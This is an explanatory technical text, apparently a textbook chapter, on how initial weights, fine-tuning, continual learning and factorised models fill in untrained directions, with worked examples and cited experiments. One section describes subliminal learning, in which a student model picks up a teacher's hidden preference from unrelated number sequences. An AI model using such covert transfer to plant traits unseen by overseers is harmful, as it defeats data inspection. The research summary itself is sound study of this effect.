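Random weights can also lower accuracy on ordinary test images if the training set is small, because training then leaves more directions untested. With 50 MNIST training images, penalised training scored 66.4% and Bayesian averaging 53.4%. With 100 images the figures were 74.3% and 65.4%, and with 1,000 they were 90.2% and 90.3%.

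Small initial weights, like the penalty, can leave dead pixels with small weights. When Izmailov and colleagues trained fully connected networks without any penalty, smaller initial weights gave better accuracy under most kinds of image corruption. With ordinary initial weights, which are already small, leaving out the penalty made little difference.

### Random initial weights when data are scarce

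Advani and Saxe worked out the cost of random initial weights for a linear model with P training examples and N features. If there are fewer examples than features and the targets contain little noise, the test error is approximately

(initial variance + true variance) × (1 − P/N) + noise variance,

where the initial and true variances describe the spread of the individual weights. This is the earlier cost formula for a random weight, summed over all unseen directions. Their inputs have an average squared length of 1, and 1 − P/N is their average exposure.

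Suppose there are half as many examples as features, the true weights have a variance of 1 and there is no noise. Training from zero weights gives a test error of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while training from random weights with a variance of 1 gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. A model that always predicts zero also has an error of 1, so the random start cancels the whole benefit of training. With clearly more examples than features, there are no unseen directions, so the initial weights stop mattering.

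Bansal, Advani and colleagues (2018), in *Minnorm training*, tested a method that explicitly searches for the smallest weights that fit the data. They trained three-layer linear networks on 150 examples, too few to cover every input direction. With gradient descent, test error rose with the size of the initial weights. With their method, test error was the same for every initial size and matched that of a model whose weights in the unseen directions they had removed by hand.

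They also trained a nonlinear network on 50,000 MNIST images. The test error was 1.82% with stochastic gradient descent, 1.74% with weight decay and 1.46% with their method. This is weaker evidence about unseen directions, because minimising the norm of a nonlinear network also changes its weights in the other directions.

In both the calculations and the experiments with linear networks, the true weights are random numbers centred on zero, so zero is the best guess by design. The results show how much random initial weights reduce accuracy when that assumption holds, but not whether it holds for real problems. In the running example, an initial second weight of 1 would improve the classifier.

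Later work extends the finding to other models. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) shows that in very wide networks, a random non-zero initial output adds a term to the test error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. In *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (2023), a factorised model was trained to recover a matrix from a limited set of measurements. With large initial weights, its training error fell towards zero while its test error stayed high.

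*Diffusion Model's Generalization Can Be Characterized by Inductive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment with diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The training data consisted of two points, (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and was almost the same as in the running example. With all initial weights set to zero, the generated points stayed essentially on the horizontal axis. With all initial weights set to one, they formed a visible arch above or below the axis after 40,000 passes through the data.

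In the diffusion model, the initial weights mainly affect how long the arch takes to disappear. Training adds noise to the two points in every direction, so the vertical direction is active and the model can learn to correct its errors there. Plain gradient descent on the original two points does not correct a linear classifier's errors in that direction.

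## Carrying over weights from earlier training

People often start training from weights learned on an earlier task instead of from zero or random numbers. Gradient descent then finds roughly the solution nearest to those weights. The solution nearest to zero is the special case where training starts from zero.

With squared loss this is exact. Training changes the weights only within the training span, so from initial weights w₀ it ends at the answer to

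minimise ‖w − w₀‖² subject to Xw = y.

The part of w₀ in unseen directions stays frozen, as it does for random initial weights, but it may now hold something useful.

### Two tasks in a row

Suppose task A has two points, (0, 1) labelled + and (0, −1) labelled −. Training on task A from zero weights gives the weights (0, 1). Task B is the running example, with (1, 0) labelled + and (−1, 0) labelled −.

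Training on B from scratch gives (1, 0), which gives the input (0, 1) a score of zero. If training on B starts from A's weights, only the first weight has to change. The result is (1, 1), which still labels (0, 1) correctly.

If B is instead the single point (1, −1) with label +, A's weights give it a score of −1, but the required score is 1. The smallest change that achieves this is to add (1, −1) to the weights, which gives (1, 0). The score of (0, 1) then drops to zero, so the classifier has lost everything it learned from task A, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

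The difference comes from the dot products, because a gradient step on a training input x changes the score of another input z in proportion to x·z. For the original task B, (1, 0)·(0, 1) = 0, so training does not change A's scores. For the replacement, (1, −1)·(0, 1) = −1, so every step that raises the new point's score lowers the score of (0, 1).

The two tasks don't contradict each other, since the weights (2, 1) solve both. But nothing in the new data favours (2, 1) over (1, 0), and (1, 0) is nearer to the starting weights.

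The logistic loss makes the forgetting worse because training continues after the score reaches 1. After about a thousand steps of size 1 on the point (1, −1), the weights are near (4.3, −3.3), and the classifier labels (0, 1) as −.

### Sequential maximum margin

The nearest-solution rule also has an exact version for classifiers. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, study a learner that meets one task after another. For each task it minimises the exponential loss plus a penalty,

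(λ/2)‖w − w_previous‖²,

where w_previous is the result of the task before. They prove that as λ shrinks towards zero, the direction of the weights approaches that of a simpler procedure, sequential maximum margin: for each new task, move to the nearest weights that give all its examples a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The first task starts from zero, so its result is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier.

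The theorem holds for almost all separable data sets, provided that the learner trains to convergence on each task and λ is the same throughout. The penalty's strength matters even though it is tiny, because the weights grow in proportion to log(1/λ) as λ shrinks. With the same λ for both tasks, A's weights and B's weights grow by the same factor, so neither set becomes negligible relative to the other. If λ for task B were the square of λ for task A, log(1/λ) would double, and A's weights would count half as much. The original task B would then lead to the direction (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 1).

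Suppose at least one classifier solves all the tasks, and let w* be the one with the smallest norm. Moving the weights to the nearest solution of a task never takes them farther from w*, because w* also solves that task. The weights start at zero, at distance ‖w*‖ from w*, so their norm never exceeds 2‖w*‖.

Getting closer to w* doesn't prevent forgetting. In the example with (1, −1), w* is (2, 1). Learning the new point moves the weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and cuts their distance to w* from 2 to 1.41, but the learner no longer gets the earlier point (0, 1) right. Evron and colleagues also construct long sequences of one-example tasks in three dimensions where the learner stays far from every joint solution, however many tasks it trains on.

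Repeating the tasks removes the problem. If the learner in the example trains on A again, its weights move from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Training again on the point (1, −1) then moves them to (1.5, 0.5). Further rounds approach (2, 1), halving the remaining distance each time. Evron and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to a joint solution, though not necessarily the joint maximum-margin solution, whenever the tasks recur in a cycle or in random order.

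### Repeated gradient training can reach the joint solution

In practice, people usually train for a fixed number of steps per task and leave out the penalty. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, show that this can lead to a different solution. They assume that one linear classifier can separate all the tasks together, that the step size is small enough, and that every support vector has a non-zero coefficient in the dual form. Under these assumptions, if the tasks recur in a cycle, the direction of the weights converges to the joint maximum-margin direction from any starting point. If the tasks come in random order, it does so with probability one.

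They give an example with three features, in which all labels are +:

| | Examples | Maximum-margin weights |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | (1, 1, 0) and (1, −2, 1) | (10, 1, 3)/11 |
| Task 2 | (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −2) | (10, 3, 1)/11 |
| Both together | All four | (1, 0, 0) |

Sequential maximum margin stops at (12, 1, 1)/11 because these weights satisfy all four conditions. They are about 10% longer than (1, 0, 0) and point nearly 7° away from it. Gradient descent with the logistic loss keeps changing the weights even after they classify every example correctly. Over many rounds, its small steps on the two tasks add up almost as if it had trained on all the data at once, and the direction of the weights approaches that of (1, 0, 0).

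Jung and colleagues also bound the forgetting within each round, measured as the average rise in a task's loss between the end of its turn and the end of the round. After J rounds, this forgetting is at most of order (log J)⁴/J². The bound depends on the dot products between examples from different tasks, after flipping the sign of each input labeled −. If none of these dot products is negative, the average forgetting in a round is never positive.

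These guarantees hold only if the model trains on the old data again. A model that trains once on a new task and never sees the old one again is like the classifier that went from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

### Why fine-tuning can spoil features it never touched

A pretrained neural network usually has features that are useful for a new task. Linear probing, the simplest way to adapt the network, keeps these features fixed and trains only the last layer. Fine-tuning trains all the layers, starting from the pretrained weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) found that fine-tuning often does better than linear probing on inputs similar to the new training data, but worse on inputs that differ from it.

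A network with one intermediate feature is enough to see how this happens. Let the true rule be (1, 2), as in the running example, and suppose earlier training has found the ideal feature,

h = 0.447x₁ + 0.894x₂,

which points in the direction (1, 2) and has length 1. The last layer multiplies h by a single number v, which starts at zero. The new training points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with targets 1 and −1.

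1. Linear probing keeps h fixed and raises v until 0.447v = 1, so v = 2.24. The network's overall weights are then (1, 2), the true rule, although the second feature was never active in the new data.
2. Fine-tuning changes v and the coefficient of x₁ together. With very small steps, the difference between their squares stays constant, and training stops when their product is 1. The coefficient has then risen from 0.447 to 1.051, and v has reached only 0.951.
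3. The coefficient of x₂ is still 0.894, because x₂ was always zero. But v multiplies this coefficient too, so the overall weight on x₂ is 0.951 × 0.894 = 0.85 instead of 2.

The first layer still retains what it learned about x₂ in earlier training. The error comes from the last layer, which adjusted to a feature that had changed for the training inputs but not for the others. The input (−1, 1) should get a score of 1, but the fine-tuned network gives it −0.15 and the wrong label. Fine-tuning still does better than training a single-layer classifier from zero, which would put no weight on x₂.

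Stopping early doesn't help in this example, since v rises steadily from zero and never gets near 2.24. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks with squared loss and very small steps. The training inputs span only some of the directions, while new inputs vary in all of them. At every moment of fine-tuning,

√(error on new inputs) ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ/√k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖)/(1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ].

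Here w* is the true rule, k is the number of intermediate features, and σ is the smallest average squared value of the new inputs along any direction. The angle θ measures how far the pretrained features are from the unseen directions, so the bound is informative only if those features respond to unseen directions. φ measures how far the initial last layer is from the right one, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. When the pretrained features are perfect (ε = 0), fine-tuning always has some error on new inputs, while linear probing has none.

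The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to make φ small by training the last layer alone (linear probing) before fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, linear probing brings v to 2.24, so the network already fits the data and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues could not prove that the remedy works with imperfect features, so the evidence for that case comes from experiments.

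### Ten tests with changed images

Kumar and colleagues used ten pairs of training and test data. In one, the networks learned to recognise bears from black bears and sloth bears, and the test images showed brown bears and polar bears. Others went from sketches to photos, paintings and clip art, or from satellite images of North America to images of Africa and Europe. The average accuracies were:

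| Method | Images like the training data | Changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the last layer beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten changed test sets. The two exceptions were new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet whose makers tried to match the original data closely. The largest gap was on the drawings, where fine-tuning scored 55.5%, training only the last layer 79.7% and the combined method 80.7%. When the changed images were used to choose each method's settings, including when to stop training, the average gap narrowed, but fine-tuning still scored lower, at 61.3% against 67.1%.

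Linear probing's advantage depends on good pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning scored 71% on new kinds of animals and linear probing scored 66%. Of the two methods, only fine-tuning can correct features that were wrong to begin with.

The evidence for the mechanism is less clear than the accuracy results. In the linear theory, features don't move at all along unseen directions. In the animal experiment, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of animals by 0.0188 on average and those of new kinds by 0.0167, a small difference with the predicted sign. Real photos of a polar bear and a black bear share most of their directions, so the theory's clean split between seen and unseen inputs probably doesn't apply. The remedy moved both sets of features by only about 0.001, as the theory predicts.

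A more recent theoretical paper, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), analyses which old features survive when a pretrained two-layer network learns one new task from the outputs of a smaller network that specialises in it. If nearly all the training inputs lie in the directions relevant to the new task, features for other tasks keep their alignment, provided that they overlap little with those directions and have more units than the new task has. Ordinary fine-tuning in this model uses inputs that vary in every direction, and it destroys old features that resemble the new one. The analysis covers only the training of the first layer, so it doesn't address the mismatch with the last layer that Kumar and colleagues describe. The experiments use synthetic data.

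### Penalties that pull towards the starting weights

Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, gradually erasing inherited weights in unseen directions. Penalising the distance from the starting weights preserves them. For example, suppose training on the original task B starts at (0, 1) and minimises half the total squared error plus 0.05 times the squared length of either the weight vector or its difference from the start. The first penalty gives (0.95, 0) and the second gives (0.95, 1). Both worsen the fit in the seen direction equally here, because the first weight started at zero. Keeping the second weight helps only if it is closer to the true weight than zero is.

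Kumar and colleagues tried such a penalty on the animal data, applying it to every layer except the last:

| Method | Familiar kinds of animals | New kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 92.4% | 58.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 97.1% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuning, pulled towards the start | 97.1% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuning, last layer ten times faster | 97.2% | 80.4% |
| Last layer only | 96.5% | 82.2% |
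| Last layer first, then everything | 97.8% | 82.6% |

The penalty closed about half the gap between fine-tuning and linear probing. This fits the small example, where limiting changes to the first layer forces v to do more of the fitting. However, the result comes from a single data set, and the penalty's strength had to be tuned, a step the combined method did not need.

A plain distance penalty treats all weights alike, although earlier tasks may depend on only some of them. Many methods therefore weight the penalty by Fisher information, which measures how strongly the outputs on earlier data respond to each change in the weights. For a linear regression model, the penalty on a change d is the sum of (d·x)² over all earlier inputs x. After task A, changing the first weight therefore adds no penalty. If the new point (1, −1) has target 1, the best solution is (2, 1), which still fits task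 A. Evron and colleagues prove that this weighting prevents all forgetting in linear regression if some solution fits every task.

They also show that the Fisher penalty can fail for classification. Suppose the earlier task has two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +, so the maximum-margin weights are (1, 1). The inputs are at right angles and equally long, so the Fisher penalty is the same as plain distance from these weights. Training on a new point (0.5, −1) with label + then moves the weights to (1.6, −0.2), which misclassifies (0, 1). The weights (4, 1) would classify all three points correctly. Regression with targets of 1 would have fixed the old weights at (1, 1), but in classification the score of (1, 0) can grow to 4 without harm, and the penalty still penalizes this growth as much as a harmful change.

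### A student that learns digits from noise

Shared initial weights can also carry knowledge between two networks. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a network with ten class outputs, one per digit, and twenty auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. A "teacher" network learns to classify MNIST digits through its class outputs and reaches 96.4% accuracy. The training doesn't target its auxiliary outputs, but it changes them because they share a hidden layer with the class outputs.

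A "student" network starts from the same initial weights as the teacher had. It sees only images of random noise, and it learns to reproduce the teacher's auxiliary outputs on them. It never sees a digit or a label, and its class outputs receive no training, so the weights that feed them keep their initial values. Li and colleagues then tested those class outputs on real digits:

| Student | Accuracy |
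|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Same initial weights, only the hidden layer trained | 73.11% |
| Different initial weights | 9.52% |
| Same initial weights, hidden layer frozen | 8.37% |
| No training | 8.37% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The student with the frozen hidden layer had to match the untrained one exactly, because training changed nothing that affects its class outputs. The informative control is the student that started from different initial weights but was otherwise trained the same way.

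The student's class weights work because they started at the same values as the teacher's, and the teacher's hidden layer learned to produce features that suit its class weights. As the student's hidden layer becomes more like the teacher's, the student's unchanged class weights can use its features to classify inputs. Researchers call this kind of transfer subliminal learning.

#### The kernel explanation

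Li and colleagues explain why the student moves in a useful direction with a simplified case. The teacher takes one training step on one digit, and the student takes one step on one noise image. The student's class scores on the digit then change by approximately

η η′ M Mᵀ g,

where η and η′ are the two step sizes, and g is the change in class scores that would reduce the teacher's error fastest. The matrix M measures how much a step on the auxiliary outputs for the noise image alters the class scores for the digit. It is a form of kernel, since it compares how two inputs respond to the same weights.

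M appears twice because the teacher's training on classes shifts its auxiliary outputs through Mᵀ, and the student then converts that shift into a change in class scores through M. With one class score and one auxiliary output, M is a single number m, and the student's class score changes by m² times a positive multiple of g. Since m² is never negative, the score can't move in the wrong direction. If the student started from different weights than the teacher, m² would be replaced by the product of two unrelated numbers, which could have either sign.

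The formula also implies that having too few auxiliary outputs limits what can transfer to the student. Accuracy rose sharply when Li and colleagues increased the number of auxiliary outputs from one to ten, and levelled off at about 83% or below. Training the student on noise worked better than training it on real digits, which the researchers attribute to noise varying in more directions.

The argument is less complete over many steps, because extra terms appear as the weights drift and different training images interfere. Li and colleagues assume that these terms average out. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this directly in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They ran a version with three auxiliary outputs from 100 random starts, and the students averaged 55.28% accuracy, ranging from 26% to 76%. The gradient that the student followed was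 almost at right angles to the gradient for classifying digits, with an average cosine of only 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small shared component at each step, accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before.

A penalty that held the student's auxiliary outputs close to their starting values early in training, then faded away, lowered accuracy only to 48.97%. The transfer slowed at first but sped up again as the penalty weakened.

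#### How close the starting weights have to be

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, varied how far the teacher moved from the shared start by changing its learning rate:

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

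The last teacher still classified digits well, and Chauhan and Shah estimated that its auxiliary outputs held almost as much information about the digit as before. The student could no longer use that information because the teacher's hidden layer had changed too much for the initial class weights to decode it. Replacing all the student's output weights with new random ones also stopped the transfer. Freezing the output weights at their shared values lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points, whereas freezing the input layer lowered it from 42.3% to 15.2%.

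The effect doesn't depend on adaptive optimisers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that plain stochastic gradient descent also produces it in the digit network. Training only the biases, the constants added at each unit, left the student near 10%.

### Language models can do without the shared start

Similar transfer happens in language models. Li and colleagues told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A fresh copy of the same model, trained on those numbers, named cats as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a copy trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. Li and colleagues did not try a student with different starting weights.

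Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did, using small Pythia models that come in versions with different initial weights and different orderings of the training text. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every comparable control student did:

| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
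|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared initial weights clearly help transfer, but it also occurred without them, even between models of different sizes and architectures. In OLMo, a second family of models, sharing the training text but not the initial weights gave a median gain of 3.4 points in successful runs, compared with 2.1 for sharing the initial weights but not the text.

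By design, the initial weights were the only link between noise images and digit classes in the digit experiment. Language models have other links, since they learn from similar text and may associate the same numbers with the same words. Tang and colleagues tested one such link by replacing the biased teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies. Students that shared the teacher's starting model still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

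## How factorised models fill in weights that were never trained

When a linear classifier trains each weight directly, the weight of a never-active feature keeps its initial value, apart from any weight decay. In a factorised model, the weight matrix is the product of two other matrices, and training adjusts those two matrices instead. Each weight depends on numbers it shares with other weights, so training some weights also changes the rest. A weight that no example tested can therefore end up far from zero, even if every weight started close to zero.

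### A table with one missing entry

Suppose a weight matrix has two rows and two columns, and the training data fix three of the four entries at 1:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | x |

Filling in such a table is called matrix completion. A typical use is predicting how viewers would rate films they haven't seen. In the terms used so far, the table holds four weights, each training example activates one feature, and x is the weight of a never-active feature.

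The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so it treats the table as one long weight vector. Here the norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0, so minimising it gives the untrained entry the usual weight of zero.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it gives a different answer. A 2×2 matrix has two singular values, σ₁ and σ₂. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries, 3 + x². Their product is the absolute value of the determinant, |x − 1|. The squared nuclear norm is therefore

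(σ₁ + σ₂)² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2σ₁σ₂ = 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|.

Below x = 1 this equals (x − 1)² + 4, which falls as x increases. Above x = 1 it equals (x + 1)², which rises as x increases, so the minimum is at x = 1.

| Missing entry | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| x = 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

When x = 1, the two rows are equal and one singular value becomes zero. The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, and keeping the nuclear norm small tends to produce a matrix of low rank.

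### How training reaches the missing entry

A factorised model represents the table as W = ABᵀ, where A has one row for each row of the table and B has one row for each column. The entry in row i and column j of W is the dot product of row i of A and row j of B.

A model with one number per row and column shows the effect. The rows have numbers a₁ and a₂, the columns have b₁ and b₂, and each entry is the product of its row and column numbers. All four numbers start at 0.5, so every entry starts at 0.25. The three known entries have a target of 1. One gradient step of size 0.1 on half their squared error raises a₁ and b₁ to 0.575, and a₂ and b₂ to 0.5375. The missing entry, a₂b₂, rises from 0.25 to 0.289 although no example tested it, because the known entry to its left trained a₂ and the known entry above it trained b₂.

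With only one number each, an exact fit forces x to be 1, because a₂b₂ = (a₂b₁)(a₁b₂)/(a₁b₁). With two numbers each, A and B can produce any 2×2 table, so an exact fit allows any x. Gradient flow still ends with x close to 1 if A and B both start at the same tiny multiple of the identity matrix. Early in training, one direction of the factors grows like e^(1.62t) while the perpendicular direction shrinks, so the table has almost rank one by the time it fits the data.

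*Depth Without the Magic* (Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár, 2021) shows the same coupling in an 11×11 matrix with a single known entry at its centre. Training the matrix directly changes only that entry. When the matrix is written as a product of two factors, gradient descent also changes other entries in the same row and column.

### Short factors and the nuclear norm

The nuclear norm enters through an identity that links it to the lengths of the factors:

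‖W‖∗ = the smallest value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) over all A and B with ABᵀ = W.

Here ‖W‖∗ is the nuclear norm and the norms on the right are Frobenius norms. A 1×1 matrix with entry 4 is a quick way to check the constants. Factoring 4 as 2 × 2 gives ½(4 + 4) = 4, and factoring it as 1 × 4 gives ½(1 + 16) = 8.5. The smallest possible value is 4, the nuclear norm of the matrix. For the table of four 1s, A and B can each be a single column of 1s, which gives ½(2 + 2) = 2, as in the table above.

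Preferring short factors therefore means preferring a product with a small nuclear norm. If the model trains its weights directly, weak weight decay moves the missing entry towards 0. If decay applies to the two factors instead, the best fit to the three known entries has a missing entry of about 1.

### Which language does a new person speak?

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this difference to explain how language models extend newly learned facts. For example, a model learns that some people live in Paris and speak French. It then learns that Raul lives in Paris, and it answers that Raul speaks French. Huang and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning because the model learned the connection in training and the question doesn't state it.

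Their simplified task has names, two relations ("lives in" and "speaks") and n pairs of a city and a language. Each name belongs to one pair. The training data include the city for every name, but the language for only m_train names in each pair. The model is tested on the languages of the other m_test names in each pair. The main experiment has 20 pairs and 80 names, so each city has four residents, and the training data include the language of only one of them.

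#### Two models that can represent the same rules

The model is a one-layer version of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Its attention weights set how much each word of the question counts. If they are fixed so that the name and the relation count equally, the score of an answer a is

score(a) = W(a, name) + W(a, relation).

Both models are linear classifiers with a separate set of weights for each answer. The direct model trains the weight matrix W itself, while the factorised model trains two matrices, called the output and value matrices, whose product is W. Huang and colleagues prove that the two models can represent exactly the same scores if the factors are wide enough, so any difference in their answers comes from training.

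Both models learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to more than two answers. As before, the weights keep growing and only their direction can settle. Huang and colleagues' first theorem describes the possible limits of that direction. For the direct model, the limit is the direction of the weights with the smallest Frobenius norm that give every correct training answer a score at least 1 higher than every wrong one. For the factorised model, it is the direction of a stationary point of the problem of minimising the lengths of the factors under the same conditions. By the identity above, the best solutions to that problem have the smallest nuclear norm.

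(The main text of the paper squares the nuclear norm in the identity, which would give 16 instead of 4 for the 1×1 example. The proof in its appendix has the correct version. The slip doesn't change the theorem, because the matrix with the smallest norm also has the smallest squared norm.)

#### Where the square root comes from

The second theorem says how far the correct language leads the other languages for a test name. In the direct model the lead is exactly 0. In the factorised model it is at least

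min(√(m_train/m_test), 1).

Since the city–language pairs are interchangeable, most of the calculation reduces to a table with two rows and a column for each name. The first row holds the name's lead for its city over the other cities, and the second holds its lead for its language over the other languages. Training requires every lead it tests to be at least 1, and in the best solution they all equal 1. A training name therefore has the column (1, 1), and a test name has the column (1, x), where x is the language lead that training never tested.

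The squared nuclear norm of this table is

2m_train + m_test + m_test x² + 2√(m_train m_test) |x − 1|.

With one name of each kind, this is 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|, the formula for the 2×2 table. Setting the slope below x = 1 to zero gives x = √(m_train/m_test). If there are more training names than test names, this value is above 1, so the minimum is at x = 1. The squared Frobenius norm lacks the last term, so it is smallest at x = 0.

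In the main experiment, one training name and three test names give a lead of √(1/3), or about 0.58. The solutions also give the score of every answer when the question asks which language a test name speaks:

| Answer | Direct model | Factorised model |
|---|---|---|
| The correct language | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Each other language | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| The person's city | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Each other city | −0.55 | −0.55 |

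The direct model ranks languages above cities, because the relation "speaks" raises the scores of all the languages. But its 20 languages are tied.

The lead depends only on the ratio of training names to test names. Even with one training name for every 99 test names, the lead is about 0.1, which is enough to rank the correct language first.

#### Why the direct model's block is zero

In the maximum-margin solution, the direct model's weights from test names to languages are all zero. The features behind these weights were active in training, since every test name occurs in a training example about its city. The gradient formula given by Huang and colleagues shows that these weights do receive a gradient, although they describe them as untouched by training. Training on the fact that Raul lives in Paris lowers the scores of all wrong answers, including every language. The same effect lowered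 the score of "horse" in a data set without horses.

The signal doesn't help select French, because it lowers all the languages equally. It is also unnecessary for the maximum-margin solution, because the relation "lives in" already places cities above languages. The zero-weight argument for the Euclidean norm therefore applies.

Huang and colleagues' third theorem covers a direct model whose attention weights are also trained. The model starts with equal weights for all the answers, and training then treats all the languages alike for a test name, so the model never gives the correct language a probability above 1/20. The test loss therefore stays at or above log 20, or about 3.0, however long training continues.

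#### The experiment and the assumptions

Huang and colleagues trained both models for 20,000 steps. Both reached zero training loss, but only the factorised model reached zero test loss. In the trained weights, the direct model's block for test names and languages was zero, while the factorised model's block had the same pattern as the one for training names.

The factors in this experiment had 128 columns, so they did not restrict the rank of the product. In a separate test with three training names per city, the factorised model solved the task with only four columns, but factors that narrow force some sharing between the weights. The result with 128 columns is better evidence about training, because a factorised model of that width could also have learned the block of zeros.

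The proofs cover less than the experiment. The first two theorems keep the attention weights fixed. The third lets them change, but only in the direct model, and it assumes the initial weights are equal. Huang and colleagues leave the factorised model with trainable attention to future work. The formula for the factorised model's lead depends on a technical condition that rules out certain asymmetric solutions.

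Training can also converge to a stationary point that is not the best solution. Suppose a model has two weights, a₁b₁ and a₂b₂, and must give the input (2, 1) a score of at least 1. The best solution uses the factors with the smallest norm, which give weights of (1/2, 0). But if a₁ and b₁ both start at zero, neither receives any gradient, because the gradient of each is multiplied by the other. The model then ends with weights in the direction (0, 1), which is only a stationary point. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that gradient flow reaches the best solution with two classes, and conjecture that the same holds with more classes under mild conditions.

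### Correct and false inferences in five language models

The one-layer model treats names and answers as arbitrary symbols, so the same calculation applies if the languages are programming languages. If the one training name from Brazil is paired with Assembly, the factorised model predicts Assembly for the other three names from Brazil too.

Huang and colleagues tested this with five open-weight language models of seven to nine billion parameters. They used 100 invented names and five pairs of facts and implications, with 20 names per pair. They fine-tuned the models on a fact about every name but an implication for only four names per pair. The pairs came from five topics. One paired cities with the languages people speak there. The others paired cities with wrong languages, countries with programming languages, professions with disliked colours, and sports with kinds of music.

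The table shows the average rank of the paired answer among ten candidates (the five facts and five implications), where 0 is first place:

| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
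| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Ranking the candidates at random would give an average of 4.5. A model that always ranked the five answers of the right kind first, but in random order, would average 2. Of the 20 averages for arbitrary pairings, 17 are below 2, though some only slightly. The exceptions are Qwen on wrong languages and programming languages, and Mistral on wrong languages.

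The strongest results are for real languages, but they are weak evidence of filling in because the models had already learned in earlier training which language people speak in Paris. With wrong languages, this earlier learning conflicts with the new pairing. The other arbitrary pairings are a cleaner test. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and topic and reported the one with the best test rank, so the table shows how strong the effect can be at a favourable setting rather than its usual strength.

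The effect also appeared with real people. The researchers took 500 people from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. The fine-tuning data included the sport for half of the people. For the other half, the sport paired with their birthplace had an average rank between 0.68 and 3.30 among 20 candidates. Picking a sport at random would give 4.5. The Llama result of 2.29 is very uncertain because its standard error is 4.26.

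These tests show that language models extend both sensible and arbitrary pairings from a few examples, as the theory predicts. The nuclear norm may not be the reason, because the theorems concern gradient descent on a single layer, whereas Huang and colleagues used AdamW to train models with many layers.

In the tests with arbitrary pairings, a low rank means that the model has made an unsupported inference, since being born in Brazil doesn't lead people to code in Assembly. Filling in the missing weight reduces the error only if the guess is closer to the true value than zero is.

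### Low rank and low nuclear norm can disagree

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues conjectured in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) that gradient descent on two factors finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm when the initial weights and steps are small enough. Their conjecture concerns squared error, where training can fit the data exactly and stop. They proved it for the special case where the measurement matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplying them doesn't matter.

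Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended this proof to products of three or more matrices. But their experiments showed that the number of factors affects the solution, which the nuclear norm alone can't explain. They filled in 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 from random subsets of the entries. With many known entries, models with two, three or four factors all recovered the true matrix, and so did minimising the nuclear norm directly. With few known entries, the factorised models were more accurate than the nuclear-norm solution, and three or four factors did better than two. The factorised models' solutions had a higher nuclear norm than the nuclear-norm solution but a lower effective rank, a measure that gives little weight to tiny singular values.

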